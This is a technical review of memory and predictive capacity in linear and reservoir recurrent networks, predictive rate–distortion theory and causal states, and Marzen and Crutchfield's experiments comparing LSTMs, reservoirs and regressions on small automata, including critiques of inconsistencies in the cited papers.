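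Gonon and Ortega's team also showed that, for linear networks with independent inputs and under mild conditions on W, memory capacity equals the rank of the matrix whose columns are v, Wv, W²v and so on up to Wᴺ⁻¹v. This matrix almost always has full rank when the weights are drawn at random from the usual distributions. Nearly every random linear network with N nodes therefore has a memory capacity of exactly N, so memory capacity can't be used to compare such networks of the same size.

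Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, found a different problem with nonlinear networks, which is that their memory capacity depends on the scale of the input. Very large inputs push every node to one of its two limits, so the state depends only on the latest symbol and memory capacity falls to 1. Very small inputs keep the nodes in their linear range, and memory capacity rises to N. Because rescaling the input can move the same network between these extremes, they conclude that the measure has no practical value.

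The general bound covers inputs that depend on each other. Let R(t) be the autocorrelation of the input, that is, the correlation between symbols t steps apart. Gonon and colleagues prove that neither capacity can exceed

N (1 + 2|R(1)| + 2|R(2)| + …)

The bound is often loose. In the paper's numerical example, a linear network with 15 nodes had a memory capacity of 15 for independent inputs. Its memory and prediction capacities both rose as the inputs became more correlated, but they stayed strictly below the bound. The bound is also looser for prediction than for memory, because the network's state depends on past inputs and is related to future inputs only through correlations in the sequence.

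### One node with a correlated input

Marzen's analysis starts from the autocorrelation of a hidden Markov process. Let M be the sum of the matrices T⁽ˣ⁾, each multiplied by the numerical value of its symbol x. For t of at least 1, the average product of two symbols t steps apart is

R(t) = π M Tᵗ⁻¹ M **1**

R(t) depends on t only through the power of T. If T is diagonalizable, as it typically is, R(t) is a weighted sum of terms λᵗ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of T. The eigenvalue 1 contributes the squared mean, which is zero here. The other eigenvalues are usually smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their terms decay. A negative eigenvalue makes the correlation alternate in sign, and a complex pair makes it oscillate.

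Marzen uses this form to derive closed-form expressions for both capacities in networks of any size. The expressions show that only the eigenvalues of W and how strongly the input drives each one matter, so a linear network does no better than a set of separate nodes, each connected only to itself.

The simplest case is one node with recurrent weight W and an input with autocorrelation R(t) = e^(−α|t|). Write λ for e^(−α). The state is the sum of all past symbols, with the symbol from k steps ago weighted by Wᵏ. Its covariance with the symbol j steps ahead is λʲ/(1 − λW), and its variance is (1 + λW)/((1 − λW)(1 − W²)). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

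m(−j) = λ²ʲ (1 − W²)/(1 − λ²W²)

Adding up over all j from 1 onwards gives the predictive capacity, and a longer calculation gives the memory capacity:

PC = λ²(1 − W²) / ((1 − λ²)(1 − λ²W²))

MC = (1 + 2λW(1 − λ²) − λ⁴W²) / ((1 − λ²)(1 − λ²W²))

For α = 0.1, neighbouring symbols have a correlation of 0.90, and the formulas give these values:

| Recurrent weight W | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
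|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.52 | 4.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.91 | 4.26 |
| 0.9 | 12.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.99 | 18.65 | 0.45 |
| approaching 1 | 20.02 | 0 |

The weight that is best for memory is the worst for prediction. With W = 0, the node holds the latest symbol, which is all that a linear predictor needs for this input. As W approaches 1, the node averages over more and more past symbols. It is then only weakly correlated with each of them (at W = 0.99, the squared correlation with even the latest symbol is only 0.10), but the squared correlations with many symbols add up to a large memory capacity.

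The limiting memory capacity is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = coth(α/2). Marzen's paper prints it as coth(e^(α/2)), which must be a misprint, since at α = 0.1 it would give 1.28 instead of 20.02. The correct value equals Gonon and colleagues' bound for a single node, so in this case a network can come arbitrarily close to that bound.

### The Wiener-filter bound

The Wiener filter is the linear combination of all past symbols that predicts a future symbol with the smallest mean squared error. A linear network also forecasts with a linear combination of past symbols, but its weights and size restrict which combinations it can form. It therefore cannot beat the Wiener filter at any lag. Let R be the matrix of correlations between past symbols, and let r_τ list the correlations of those symbols with the one τ steps after the next. Marzen's bound is then

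PC ≤ Σ r_τᵀ R⁻¹ r_τ, summed over τ = 0, 1, 2, …

This bound depends only on the input. Memory capacity can grow in proportion to the number of nodes, but predictive capacity levels off once the network has extracted all the information from the past that is useful for linearly predicting the future. For the exponential input above, the bound is 4.52, and the node with W = 0 reaches it.

A more complex input mixes a slow and a fast timescale, with R(t) = ½e^(−0.1|t|) + ½e^(−|t|). The latest symbol is no longer enough, because some averaging helps separate the slow component from the fast one. Marzen reports that the best weight W is about 0.8 and that one node then reaches a predictive capacity of about 1.65, against a bound of 1.652. The bound is correct, but her own formula gives a capacity of 1.44 at W = 0.8 and a maximum of 1.60 at W = 0.53. One node thus reaches 97 per cent of the bound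 for this input, less than the 99 per cent the paper claims for optimized nodes in general.

Two nodes are enough to close the gap. The Wiener filter for this input combines the latest symbol with a single decaying average, so a network with one node of weight 0 and another of weight about 0.74 reaches 1.652 exactly.

Marzen also drew linear networks at random and trained only their readouts. These networks needed about five nodes to reliably match the optimized single node in both capacities. She concludes that adjusting the recurrent weights can shrink a reservoir by half an order of magnitude. This is a modest gain for a linear network, where extra nodes add little computation, and she leaves open whether the factor of five holds for nonlinear networks or more complicated inputs.

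### Where linear prediction and causal states part company

Predictive capacity depends on the process only through its autocorrelation, but two processes with the same autocorrelation can differ greatly in how predictable they are. For example, a source might emit two fair coin tosses as 0s and 1s, then emit 1 if they differed and 0 if they agreed, and then start again. Any two symbols are independent, so R(t) is zero at every lag except 0. Gonon and colleagues prove that this alone makes the predictive capacity of a linear network zero. Yet an observer who knows where each group of three begins can predict every third symbol with certainty and reach an overall accuracy of 2/3. The network may hold the two coin tosses in its state, but no linear readout can compute whether they differ.

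Linear prediction works almost perfectly on the Simple Nonunifilar Source, even though the process has infinitely many causal states. The correlation between neighbouring symbols is −1/3, and symbols further apart are uncorrelated. A single linear node with W = 0.38 reaches the Wiener bound, a predictive capacity of 0.1273. Prediction from the true causal states gives 0.1288, so the node achieves 99 per cent of the optimum.

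Despite its high predictive capacity, the node makes different forecasts for pasts in the same causal state. After any 0 the next symbol is certain to be 1, so the probability of another 0 should be zero. The node gives it a "probability" of 0.02 if the preceding symbols were all 1s, and −0.03 if there was one other 0 two steps earlier.

The linear measure works better for the Even Process than one might expect. When state A emits 0 and 1 with equal probability, the process has the autocorrelation 1, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16 and so on. Marzen, who uses the process to test nonlinear networks, instead gives (−1/2)^|t|, which is the autocorrelation of the Golden Mean Process, a different two-state process in which a 0 never follows a 0. If Marzen's formula were right, a linear predictor would need only the latest symbol, and a network could reach the linear bound while ignoring parity. The mistake may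 come from Marzen's assumption that the sum of powers λᵗ also holds at t = 0, which fails for the Even Process.

With the correct values, one linear node has a predictive capacity of

PC = (1 − W) / (6(2 + W))

This is 1/12 at W = 0 and rises to the bound of 1/3 as W approaches −1. In that limit, with the original symbols 0 and 1 as input, the update becomes h′ = x − h. A node that starts at 0 in state A tracks parity exactly as the nonlinear node of the previous section does. The linear node works because the Even Process emits 0s only in state A, where h is already 0. A linear node that starts at the wrong value never recovers, whereas the next 0 resets the nonlinear node.

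Marzen sampled tanh networks with up to about ten nodes and found that they fell short of the linear bound. She suggests that nonlinear networks have more difficulty predicting well. But all the weights in her networks lay between 0 and 1. A matrix of positive numbers has a positive leading eigenvalue, and in random matrices of this kind the other eigenvalues are usually much smaller. Such networks can hardly imitate a node with a weight near −1, so the choice of weights may explain their poor results on an Even Process.

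*The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) proves a similar restriction for noise-free signals. A linear reservoir with a linear readout can predict such a signal exactly only if some finite-dimensional linear system could generate it.

### Do reservoirs work best at the edge of instability?

Christopher Langton's idea that computation is richest at the "edge of chaos", the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour, led many researchers to tune reservoirs to that point. For a linear network, the corresponding edge is where the largest eigenvalue of W reaches 1 in size and the network loses the echo state property. The single-node results show why the best setting depends on the input:

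| Input | Best weight for prediction | Predictive capacity | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential, rate 0.1 | 0 | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| Two exponentials, rates 0.1 and 1 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Simple Nonunifilar Source | 0.38 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Even Process, equal probabilities in A | approaching −1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Only the Even Process requires a weight at the edge, and that weight must be negative. Tuning the node to the opposite edge, W = 1, would reduce its predictive capacity to zero.

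Hsu and Marzen (2020), in *Time cells might be optimized for predictive capacity*, carried the comparison over to continuous time. Time cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular delays after an event. One theory models each of them as a leaky integrator, a linear node that forgets its input at a rate s, so that the edge of instability lies at s = 0. For an input with autocorrelation e^(−λ|t|), their formulas give one such node a predictive capacity of

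PC = s / (2λ(λ + s))

Predictive capacity increases steadily with the forgetting rate s, so the best predictor forgets instantly and depends only on the current input. Memory capacity is greatest as s approaches 0, except for strongly oscillating inputs, where some forgetting improves memory. For inputs whose correlations decay as a power law, as those of natural video roughly do, an intermediate rate can be best for prediction if the decay is slow enough.

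Biological time cells have finite, nonzero forgetting rates. Hsu and Marzen obtain such rates for a wider range of inputs by adding a second neuron that passes on the current input, so the time cell can supply information about the past. The two nodes in the network for the two-timescale input have the same division of roles. Hsu and Marzen conclude that prediction explains time cells better than memory does, but note that oscillating natural inputs would weaken the case. *New analytic formulae for memory and prediction functions in reservoir computers* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to reservoirs with time delays.

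Hsu and Marzen later defended the edge in *Strange Properties of Linear Reservoirs in the Infinitely Large Limit* (2023). They argue that if the relevant correlations are never negative, prediction has a local maximum where the nodes' forgetting rates are all close to zero but not exactly equal to one another. They add that this is usually not the global maximum.

The claim conflicts with their earlier formula, in which a node at the edge predicts nothing and its predictions improve as it moves away from the edge. Adding nodes does not remove the conflict, because if all the rates approach zero together, every node averages over a period much longer than the input's correlation time, and the network loses information about the present. The derivation appears to contain a sign error, since it minimises the term for the variance explained by the readout, which should be maximised.

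Their numerical result about size does not depend on that argument. They used random linear reservoirs to predict one coordinate of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, a short time ahead. Results varied widely between reservoirs with 5 nodes, but with 500 nodes the squared correlations were all close to 0.9999. In large reservoirs, performance depends on the method for drawing the weights but varies little from one draw to another.

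Evidence on nonlinear reservoirs also goes against a universal rule that the edge of chaos is best. *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019) describes simulations in which performance at the edge was sometimes the best and sometimes poor. To find out why, Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, built 100-node reservoirs with polynomial update rules and searched at random for parameters that gave the best performance at the edge and for others that gave it elsewhere.

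One reservoir, which had to infer one coordinate of the Lorenz system from another, had the smallest error just before it became unstable. With different parameters, the same type of reservoir did worse as it approached instability, because its state was no longer a reliable function of the driving system's state. A third reservoir, driven by a different system, kept that reliable relationship but produced signals whose frequencies matched the target poorly. Reservoir behaviour became more varied, as measured by entropy, closer to instability, even where performance fell.

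Because Carroll searched for both kinds of case, we can't tell from his results how often the rule fails. He notes that many simulations have confirmed the rule, mostly with tanh nodes. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, accepts his conclusion that the rule does not always hold. Marzen and Crutchfield's choice of tanh reservoirs near the edge was therefore a reasonable default, but a reservoir might do better on a given process than they found if the experimenter tuned the scale of W to that process.

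## The smallest memory that a given accuracy requires

Rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits of memory a network needs to predict with a given accuracy. The capacities of linear networks, which are sums of squared correlations, measure neither this minimum nor the number of bits a network actually uses. Claude Shannon developed the theory for channels too small to carry a message without error. An encoder replaces the message with one of a limited number of codewords, and a decoder reconstructs the message from the codeword as accurately as possible. The rate is the number of codeword bits per message symbol, and the distortion is the average reconstruction error.

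In the predictive version, the encoder reads the past of a process and produces a code Z. The decoder sees only Z and predicts the future. Mutual information, written I[X; Y], is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, and it measures both sides of the trade-off:

rate = I[past; Z]

predictiveness = I[Z; future]

The distortion is the excess entropy minus the predictiveness, which is the predictable information that the code has lost. The predictive rate–distortion curve gives the lowest rate for each level of distortion. To trace it, one chooses the encoder that maximises

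I[Z; future] − λ I[past; Z]

and repeats the calculation for different values of λ. This number acts as a price for memory, in bits of prediction per bit stored. The encoder never sees the future, so predictiveness cannot exceed the rate, and at a price of 1 or more the best code stores nothing. As the price falls, it becomes worthwhile to store more.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek had proposed this objective, the information bottleneck, for any pair of variables. Shalizi and Crutchfield soon pointed out its connection with causal states in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000).

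### Causal states as the lossless limit

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, applied the method to time series. The best encoder assigns a past to the codeword z with a probability proportional to

P(z) exp(−D/λ)

where D measures how far the future probabilities given that past differ from those given z. At a high price the assignment is blurred, and the same past may receive any of several codewords. As λ approaches 0, each past goes with certainty to the codeword whose predictions match it best. Still and colleagues proved that the resulting groups of pasts are the causal states.

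The proof requires the penalty on memory, λ, to be small but positive. At λ = 0, a code that splits causal states scores as well as the causal states themselves. Recurrent networks are ordinarily trained only to predict, which corresponds to λ = 0, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to merge pasts that belong to the same causal state.

Away from the limit, the shape of the curve depends on the process. The repeating sequence 0011 has four causal states and a statistical complexity of 2 bits, and a code that keeps 1 bit captures exactly 1 bit about the future. It is harder to compress the source from the previous section, which emits two coin tosses and then a symbol for whether they differed. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, this source has eight states. Still and colleagues found that a four-state code with a third of the full memory captures half of the predictable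 information, and that capturing 90 per cent takes about 70 per cent of the memory.

### Replacing infinite pasts by causal states

These calculations use a table with a row for every past and a column for every future, so both must have a fixed length. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, put the practical limit for binary sequences at about 16 symbols on each side. For the Even Process with equal probabilities in state A, capturing 90 per cent of the excess entropy requires pasts and futures of eight symbols. Still and colleagues had used pasts of three symbols and futures of two, which capture 0.29 of the 0.92 bits, or 32 per cent (Marzen and Crutchfield give 27 per cent). The short window also produced a spurious third state for the past 111, because it doesn't show whether the full run of 1s is odd or even. This raised the entropy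 of the states from 0.92 to about 1.5 bits.

Marzen and Crutchfield avoid the cut-off by compressing causal states instead of pasts. This loses nothing, because any encoder of pasts can be replaced by one whose only input is the causal state. In each state, the new encoder picks each codeword with the probability that the original gave it, averaged over the pasts in that state. The future depends on the past only through the causal state, so the two codes are equally predictive. The new code ignores differences between pasts within a state, so its rate is no higher. The same argument works for futures, grouped by the probabilities they give for the past. The infinite table then shrinks to one with a row for each causal state and a column for each group of futures.

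For the Even Process this table is two by two. The future determines the state just as the past does, so any information a code keeps about the state is also information about the future. The curve is therefore a straight line on which predictiveness equals rate, up to 0.811 bits for the version with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The best code stores nothing if the weight on rate relative to predictiveness is above 1, and both causal states if it is below 1. When Marzen and Crutchfield clustered sequences of two to five symbols instead, they got curved lines that greatly overstated the rate.

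The curve for the Random Insertion Process has a bend. The process emits a fair coin toss, inserts a second toss if the first was 0, then always emits a 1 and starts again. Its causal states are A (before the first toss), B (before the inserted toss) and C (before the certain 1), with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. A code that separates only C from the other states uses 0.97 bits of memory and provides 0.97 bits about the future. Separating A from B as well uses another 0.55 bits but provides only 0.28. The gain is half the added memory because a 1 leads from either state to C, after which the future doesn't depend on whether the process was in A or B. The best code therefore merges A and B when each added bit of memory must provide more than half a bit about the future, and keeps all three states when the requirement is lower.

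A process with infinitely many causal states can still be predicted well with little memory. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, Marzen and Crutchfield found that codes based on only the latest symbol come close to the optimal curve at low rates. They had to approximate the source with pasts of ten symbols because their method requires a finite table. The method also requires a known ε-machine. Its search for the best code can stop at a local optimum, so they ran it from 500 random starting points for each weighting of memory against accuracy.

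### Grading a network by its guesses

In the lossless limit, the code consists of the causal states only if the distortion depends on the full set of future probabilities. If only some feature of the future matters, a coarser code may be enough. Marzen and Crutchfield use such a variant when they compare trained networks. They suppose that a network must send its guess about the next binary symbol through a channel, and they treat the guess itself as the code. Accuracy is the probability that the guess is correct, and the rate–accuracy curve gives the smallest I[causal state; guess] for each accuracy.

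For a trained network, they take the rate to be the entropy of its guesses, which is at most 1 bit. On the Even Process with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, some simple predictors have these values:

| Predictor | Share of guesses that are 1 | Rate (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Guesses 1 only after 01 | 1/6 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| Repeats the last symbol | 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
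| Best guess from three symbols | 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.722 |
| Best guess from five symbols | 5/18 | 0.852 | 0.741 |
| Best guess from the causal state | 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.750 |

(Marzen and Crutchfield's plots appear to measure the rate in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the optimum is at 0.56 on their axis.)

The first and last predictors in the table lie on the curve, because no rate can be lower than 0 and no predictor can reach an accuracy of 0.75 without guessing 0 in state A and 1 in state B. A network that has learned nothing and always guesses 0 is therefore at distance zero from the curve, as is a network that has learned the process perfectly. Distance from the curve measures how efficiently a network uses its rate, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

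Between these two ends, part of an ordinary network's distance from the curve is unavoidable. At an accuracy of 2/3 the curve lies at about 0.26 bits, but a predictor whose guess is fixed by the past needs a rate of at least 0.65 bits, because at least a sixth of its guesses must be 1. This follows because each guess of 1 adds at most one correct answer compared with always guessing 0. To reach 0.26 bits, the encoder must randomise its guesses or encode many of them together. An ordinary network does neither, so a moderately accurate one would lie above the curve even if its guesses had the lowest rate possible for such a predictor.

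The table also shows that the rate does not measure memory inside the predictor. The five-symbol predictor has to remember more than the predictor that repeats the last symbol, but its guesses have lower entropy. A predictor with an odd-length window guesses 1 when the window is all 1s, and it makes this extra guess less often when the window is longer. This may partly explain why Marzen and Crutchfield, to their surprise, found no trained predictor with a rate below the optimum on this process. They state that they count only the resources needed to communicate a prediction and ignore those needed to form it.

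As with the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a predictor that always guesses 1 achieves the best possible accuracy for the Random Insertion Process, which is 0.7, at a rate of zero. But giving the correct probabilities of longer futures requires 1.52 bits of memory, the process's full statistical complexity. Marzen and Crutchfield exclude processes of this kind from their comparison.

### Estimating the curve with neural networks

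For most real sequences, nobody knows the ε-machine. Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, estimate the curve from samples alone. Their encoder is an LSTM that reads 15 symbols and computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. The code Z, a list of real numbers, is a random draw from this distribution. A second LSTM uses Z to predict the next 15 symbols. The random noise limits how much Z can convey about the past, which allows the penalty on memory to work.

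One cannot calculate the rate exactly, because that would require the overall distribution of codes, averaged over every possible past. Hahn and Futrell train a third network to supply an approximate distribution q(Z), and they minimise

−log P(future | Z) + λ log [P(Z | past) / q(Z)]

averaged over the data. The average log-probability of data is highest under the true distribution, so an imperfect decoder can only make the first term too large, and an imperfect q can only make the ratio in the second too large. Apart from sampling error, the measured prediction loss and rate are therefore upper bounds on the true values for that encoder. Their estimate of predictiveness does not have this guarantee, because it is the difference between two quantities that are both upper bounds.

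The method was tested on the Even Process and the Random Insertion Process, with 3 million training sequences and 1,000 runs for each process. Each run used a random weight for memory relative to accuracy. Individual runs varied, but most came close to the exact curve, and the boundary formed by all the runs matched it well. The method did much better than clustering sequences of up to five symbols, though clustering was given only 3,000 sequences because it requires so much computation.

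The codes also reproduced the causal states of the Random Insertion Process. At λ = 0.6, Hahn and Futrell found that A and B shared one cluster, as expected from the bend at one half. At λ = 0.25, each of the three states had its own cluster. Appending a symbol to a past moved its code between clusters in the same way that the symbol moves the ε-machine between states. A few pasts were compatible with both A and C, and their codes fell between those two clusters. This is good evidence that an LSTM can learn causal states from data, but the process had only three of them and training explicitly penalized memory. The result does not show that an LSTM trained only to predict would do the same.

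In another test, the past was 15 random draws from three symbols, and the future repeated them in reverse order. Each of the roughly 14 million possible pasts is its own causal state. After 3 million training sequences, the network predicted new sequences almost perfectly, so it had not just memorised the states. But it overestimated the rate, and needed 6 million sequences to bring it close to the 24 bits that the task requires.

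That overestimate matters for Hahn and Futrell's results on natural language. They first replaced the words of English texts with 20 part-of-speech tags, using a corpus of about 586,000 words. Predictiveness at first grew roughly in proportion to the rate, then levelled off near 1.6 bits while the rate rose to about 29 bits. The curve had the same shape for words in English, Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, with rates up to about 87 bits, more than ten times the highest predictiveness. A small memory is enough for a fair approximation, and each further improvement requires more additional memory than the last.

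Hahn and Futrell suggest, from a curve fitted to these results, that the statistical complexity of language may be infinite. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. A past of 15 tags from a set of 20 contains at most 65 bits, so the rate in the experiment could not grow without limit, and the claim depends on extending the fitted curve to longer pasts. The measured rates are also upper bounds, from corpora of at most one or two million words. Their more cautious proposal, to describe language by the whole curve instead of by its statistical complexity, does not depend on whether that complexity is infinite.

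*Data-Driven Neural Estimation of Indirect Rate-Distortion Function* (2024) extends neural estimation to cases where the encoder cannot observe the quantity that the decoder must reconstruct. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) describes networks that cover a range of trade-offs between rate and distortion after one round of training, whereas Hahn and Futrell had to train a new network for each trade-off.

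### Which memory to measure

The entropy of a network's guesses determines how large a channel another device needs to receive them, and it is easy to estimate from the output alone. But two networks that make the same guesses have the same entropy, even if one has a single node that tracks parity and the other has a hundred nodes that also retain irrelevant details of the past.

Statistical complexity should be compared with the information that the hidden state holds about the past. This information is hard to measure, and it may not be finite for a noise-free network with real-valued states. For example, the linear node that stores the whole past in the base-three digits of its state has unlimited memory by this measure. A researcher must therefore assume some amount of noise or rounding, and the result depends on the amount chosen. Hahn and Futrell's encoder includes noise by design,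 so its rate is well defined.

The number of nodes measures how large a network someone has to build and train, but it limits the number of bits the network can store only if the precision of each node is fixed. A single node can track the Even Process or record an endless past, so the node count does not show which of these a network is doing.

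## Prediction tests on automata with up to four states

Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield trained LSTMs, reservoir computers and logistic regressions on hundreds of small ε-machines, and compared each one's accuracy with the calculated optimum. They wanted to know whether a 1989 experiment, in which the nodes of a small recurrent network came to correspond to the states of an automaton, was typical. Their two reports of the results conflict. In the 2019 preprint, the LSTMs were slightly the most accurate predictors on average, but in the 2022 journal article they were the least accurate by a wide margin.

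### The automata

*Enumerating Finitary Processes* (Johnson, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2010) presents a program that lists every automaton of a certain type. The program encodes each automaton as a string of numbers that give the destination of every transition, with −1 for a missing transition. The Even Process has states A and B, numbered 0 and 1, and its string is 0, 1, −1, 0. The first two numbers are the destinations from A on the symbols 0 and 1, and the last two are the destinations from B. Renumbering the states can give a different string for the same automaton, so the program keeps only the string that comes first in a fixed order.

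For binary sequences, the list has 1 automaton with one state, 7 with two, 78 with three and 1,388 with four. Four-state automata make up 94 per cent of the 1,474, so they largely determine any average over the list.

The list contains only automata whose states remain distinct when all the transitions out of a state are equally likely. Such states can differ only in which strings they allow. If every state allowed both symbols, every string would be possible from every state, and the states would be indistinguishable. So every automaton on the list with more than one state has a state, like B in the Even Process, from which the next symbol is certain. The tests therefore exclude processes in which every state allows both symbols but with different probabilities.

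Marzen and Crutchfield drew the remaining probabilities at random from a uniform distribution. They discarded an automaton if its best predictor always guesses the same symbol, as the Even Process's does whenever state A emits 0 less than half the time. If each state is equally likely to favour either symbol, all the states favour the same one in about one in eight four-state automata. Discarding these should leave well over 1,200 automata.

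The numbers in the two versions do not fit this. The preprint gives 1,755 distinct automata in one place and 1,388 in another, and the article gives 798. Since 1,755 exceeds the size of the list, some structures must have appeared with more than one set of probabilities. Neither version explains why the number fell to 798.

### Training and scoring

Each automaton generated 5,000 symbols. Marzen and Crutchfield trained the predictors on the first half and counted correct predictions on the second. For the two processes they discuss individually, the regressions used the last 1 to 10 symbols, the reservoirs had 1 to 61 nodes, and the LSTMs had 1 to 121. Changing the LSTMs' learning rate and training algorithm made little difference.

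The 2022 article adds regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The penalty applied to either the absolute values of the weights or their squares, and Marzen and Crutchfield chose its type and strength using separate validation data.

They express the shortfall in accuracy as a percentage of the best possible accuracy. Always guessing 0 on the Even Process, for example, gives a shortfall of 33 per cent. For their second score, they divide rate and accuracy by the optimal predictor's values, then measure the distance from the rate–accuracy curve, which gives the lowest rate that each accuracy requires.

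A test on 2,500 symbols has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points when the true accuracy is 0.75. Some shortfalls in the article were negative because a predictor beat the optimum by luck. Differences of a point or two on one automaton therefore mean little, but averages over hundreds of automata are much steadier. These averages appear to include predictors of every size, down to one-node networks, since Marzen and Crutchfield give separate figures for the best size on each automaton.

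### The Even Process and its three-state relative

On the Even Process, the LSTMs came closest to the optimum, with accuracies slightly below 0.75. Reservoirs and regressions did worse but stayed within about 13 per cent of the optimum. Most of that gap need not be due to bad training, because even the best possible guess from a single symbol falls 11 per cent short. Larger networks and longer windows did better.

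A regression on ten symbols could make the best guesses for its window and reach 0.749 if its weights alternated in sign and shrank quickly, so that the most recent 0 determined the guess. But training maximises likelihood, and such weights give the wrong probabilities. The second-to-last symbol should affect the prediction only when the last symbol was 1, because it then separates state B from an uncertain case. A regression gives each symbol one fixed weight, so it cannot meet this condition.

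Marzen and Crutchfield noticed that the results of all three methods lay along a single curve in the plane of rate and accuracy, and suspected some hidden simplicity. One-sided errors would explain it. Guessing 0 in state B loses a certain success, while guessing 1 in state A costs only a third of a success on average, so a trained predictor should mostly err by guessing 1 too often. If it never misses state B and guesses 1 on a share s of all steps, then

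accuracy = 3/4 − (s − 1/4)/3

The rate is the entropy of the guesses, which also depends only on s. All such predictors, including those with windows of one, three and five symbols, therefore lie on one curve. Their rates exceed the optimal rate whenever s is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4.

The Neven Process was harder to predict. It is in state A on every second step, and in between it is either in B, which can emit either symbol, or in C, which always emits a 0. The probabilities in Marzen and Crutchfield's diagram imply a maximum accuracy of 0.736. The best predictor reached about 97 per cent of the optimum, and the worst about 85 per cent.

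To predict this process well, a network has to identify the A steps. A 1 directly after a 0 reveals them. A regression adds separate contributions from the two symbols, so it cannot respond to their combination. A recurrent network can, but it then has to keep track of the alternation through stretches that do not reveal it.

### Two versions with opposite rankings

The results over all the automata changed as follows:

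| Result (per cent) | LSTM | Reservoir | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shortfall in accuracy, 2019 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Mean shortfall in accuracy, 2022 | 21.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Worst shortfall at the best size, 2019 | 4.6 | 9.7 | 27.3 |
| Worst shortfall at the best size, 2022 | 50 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| Mean distance from the curve, 2022 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The 2022 article still contains sentences from the preprint that contradict its own numbers. It puts the average shortfall of the three methods at roughly 5 per cent, although the new averages have a mean of 9.2 per cent. It ranks LSTMs first, reservoirs second and regressions third, and gives 5 per cent as the worst failure of the best LSTM. A figure caption says LSTMs have "far higher predictive accuracies", but the text beside it reports that they have the largest shortfall.

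The preprint's three worst cases (4.6, 9.7 and 27.3) reappear in the article's paragraph on distances from the curve, just before the new worst cases. These older figures are probably left over, so the worst distances in the new experiment remain unknown. The passage praising the LSTMs on the Even Process is nearly the same in both versions and may describe the older runs. Marzen and Crutchfield's web page lists the journal article with the preprint's abstract.

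The new numbers deserve more weight than the old sentences because they match the article's abstract and its conclusion that LSTMs are less accurate. Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the LSTMs' lower accuracy to overfitting, but the 2019 LSTMs trained on series of the same length, apparently without any regularisation, and fell only 3.9 per cent short. Regularisation should reduce overfitting, and the other two methods did improve in the version that used it. The change of automata is also an unlikely cause, because it did not hurt the reservoirs or the regressions.

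### Could the LSTMs have been guessing a constant?

A more likely cause is that many LSTMs in the second study guessed the same symbol after every past, though this is only an inference from the published figures. Too strong a penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so the predicted probability no longer depends on the past and the network always guesses the more common symbol. Stopping training too early can have the same effect. Such a network lies exactly on the rate–accuracy curve however inaccurate it is, as does the predictor that always guesses 0 on the Even Process.

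This would explain how accuracy can fall 21.5 per cent short when the distance from the curve is only 0.8 per cent. Ordinary mistakes would not explain it. For example, a predictor that guesses 1 on the Even Process only after 01 is 11 per cent short of the best accuracy, but it is also about 9 per cent away from the curve.

The worst case is also consistent with always guessing the more common symbol. That symbol makes up at least half of any binary sequence, so this strategy can never fall more than 50 per cent short. The shortfall is exactly 50 per cent for the repeating sequence 0011, which is on the list of automata. Marzen and Crutchfield also mention one predictor on the Neven Process that had a rate of zero and was "spitting out the same symbol".

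But constant guessing would have to have been very common to explain the average of 21.5 per cent. If the other LSTMs were as accurate as the reservoirs, at least two in five LSTMs would have to guess a constant, and more than three in five if doing so typically hurts accuracy as much as it does on the Even Process. Such a frequent failure should have shown up in the validation data, unless every penalty that Marzen and Crutchfield tried was too strong or the training itself was faulty. The rates of the individual LSTMs would show whether this happened, but the article gives only their distances from the curve.

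Marzen and Crutchfield call the LSTMs excellent extractors of predictive features and leave the mechanism to future research. If the small distances came from networks that made the same guess at every step, those networks extracted nothing about the past.

### Which automata are hard to predict?

Marzen and Crutchfield expected a process to be harder to predict the more random it is (measured by its entropy rate) and the more memory it has (measured by its statistical complexity). They used linear regression to estimate each method's smallest shortfall on an automaton from these two measures. R² is the share of the variation in shortfall between automata that the two measures account for.

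| R² for the shortfall in accuracy | LSTM | Reservoir | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.132 |

The preprint gives distances from the curve of 0.002, 0.12 and 0.15. In the article, the shortfall increased with statistical complexity for all three methods, and with entropy rate for reservoirs and regressions but not for LSTMs. The article repeats the preprint's remark that the LSTMs' accuracy has little correlation with either quantity, although the LSTMs now have the highest R² of the three methods.

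The two properties therefore account for at most a quarter of the variation. Statistical complexity measures how much a predictor must remember, but not how hard it is to get that information from recent symbols. The repeating sequence 0011 has a statistical complexity of 2 bits, the most that four states can have, yet a regression on the last two symbols predicts it perfectly because each symbol is the opposite of the one two steps earlier. The Even Process has a statistical complexity of only 0.811 bits, but no finite window of past symbols is enough to predict it optimally.

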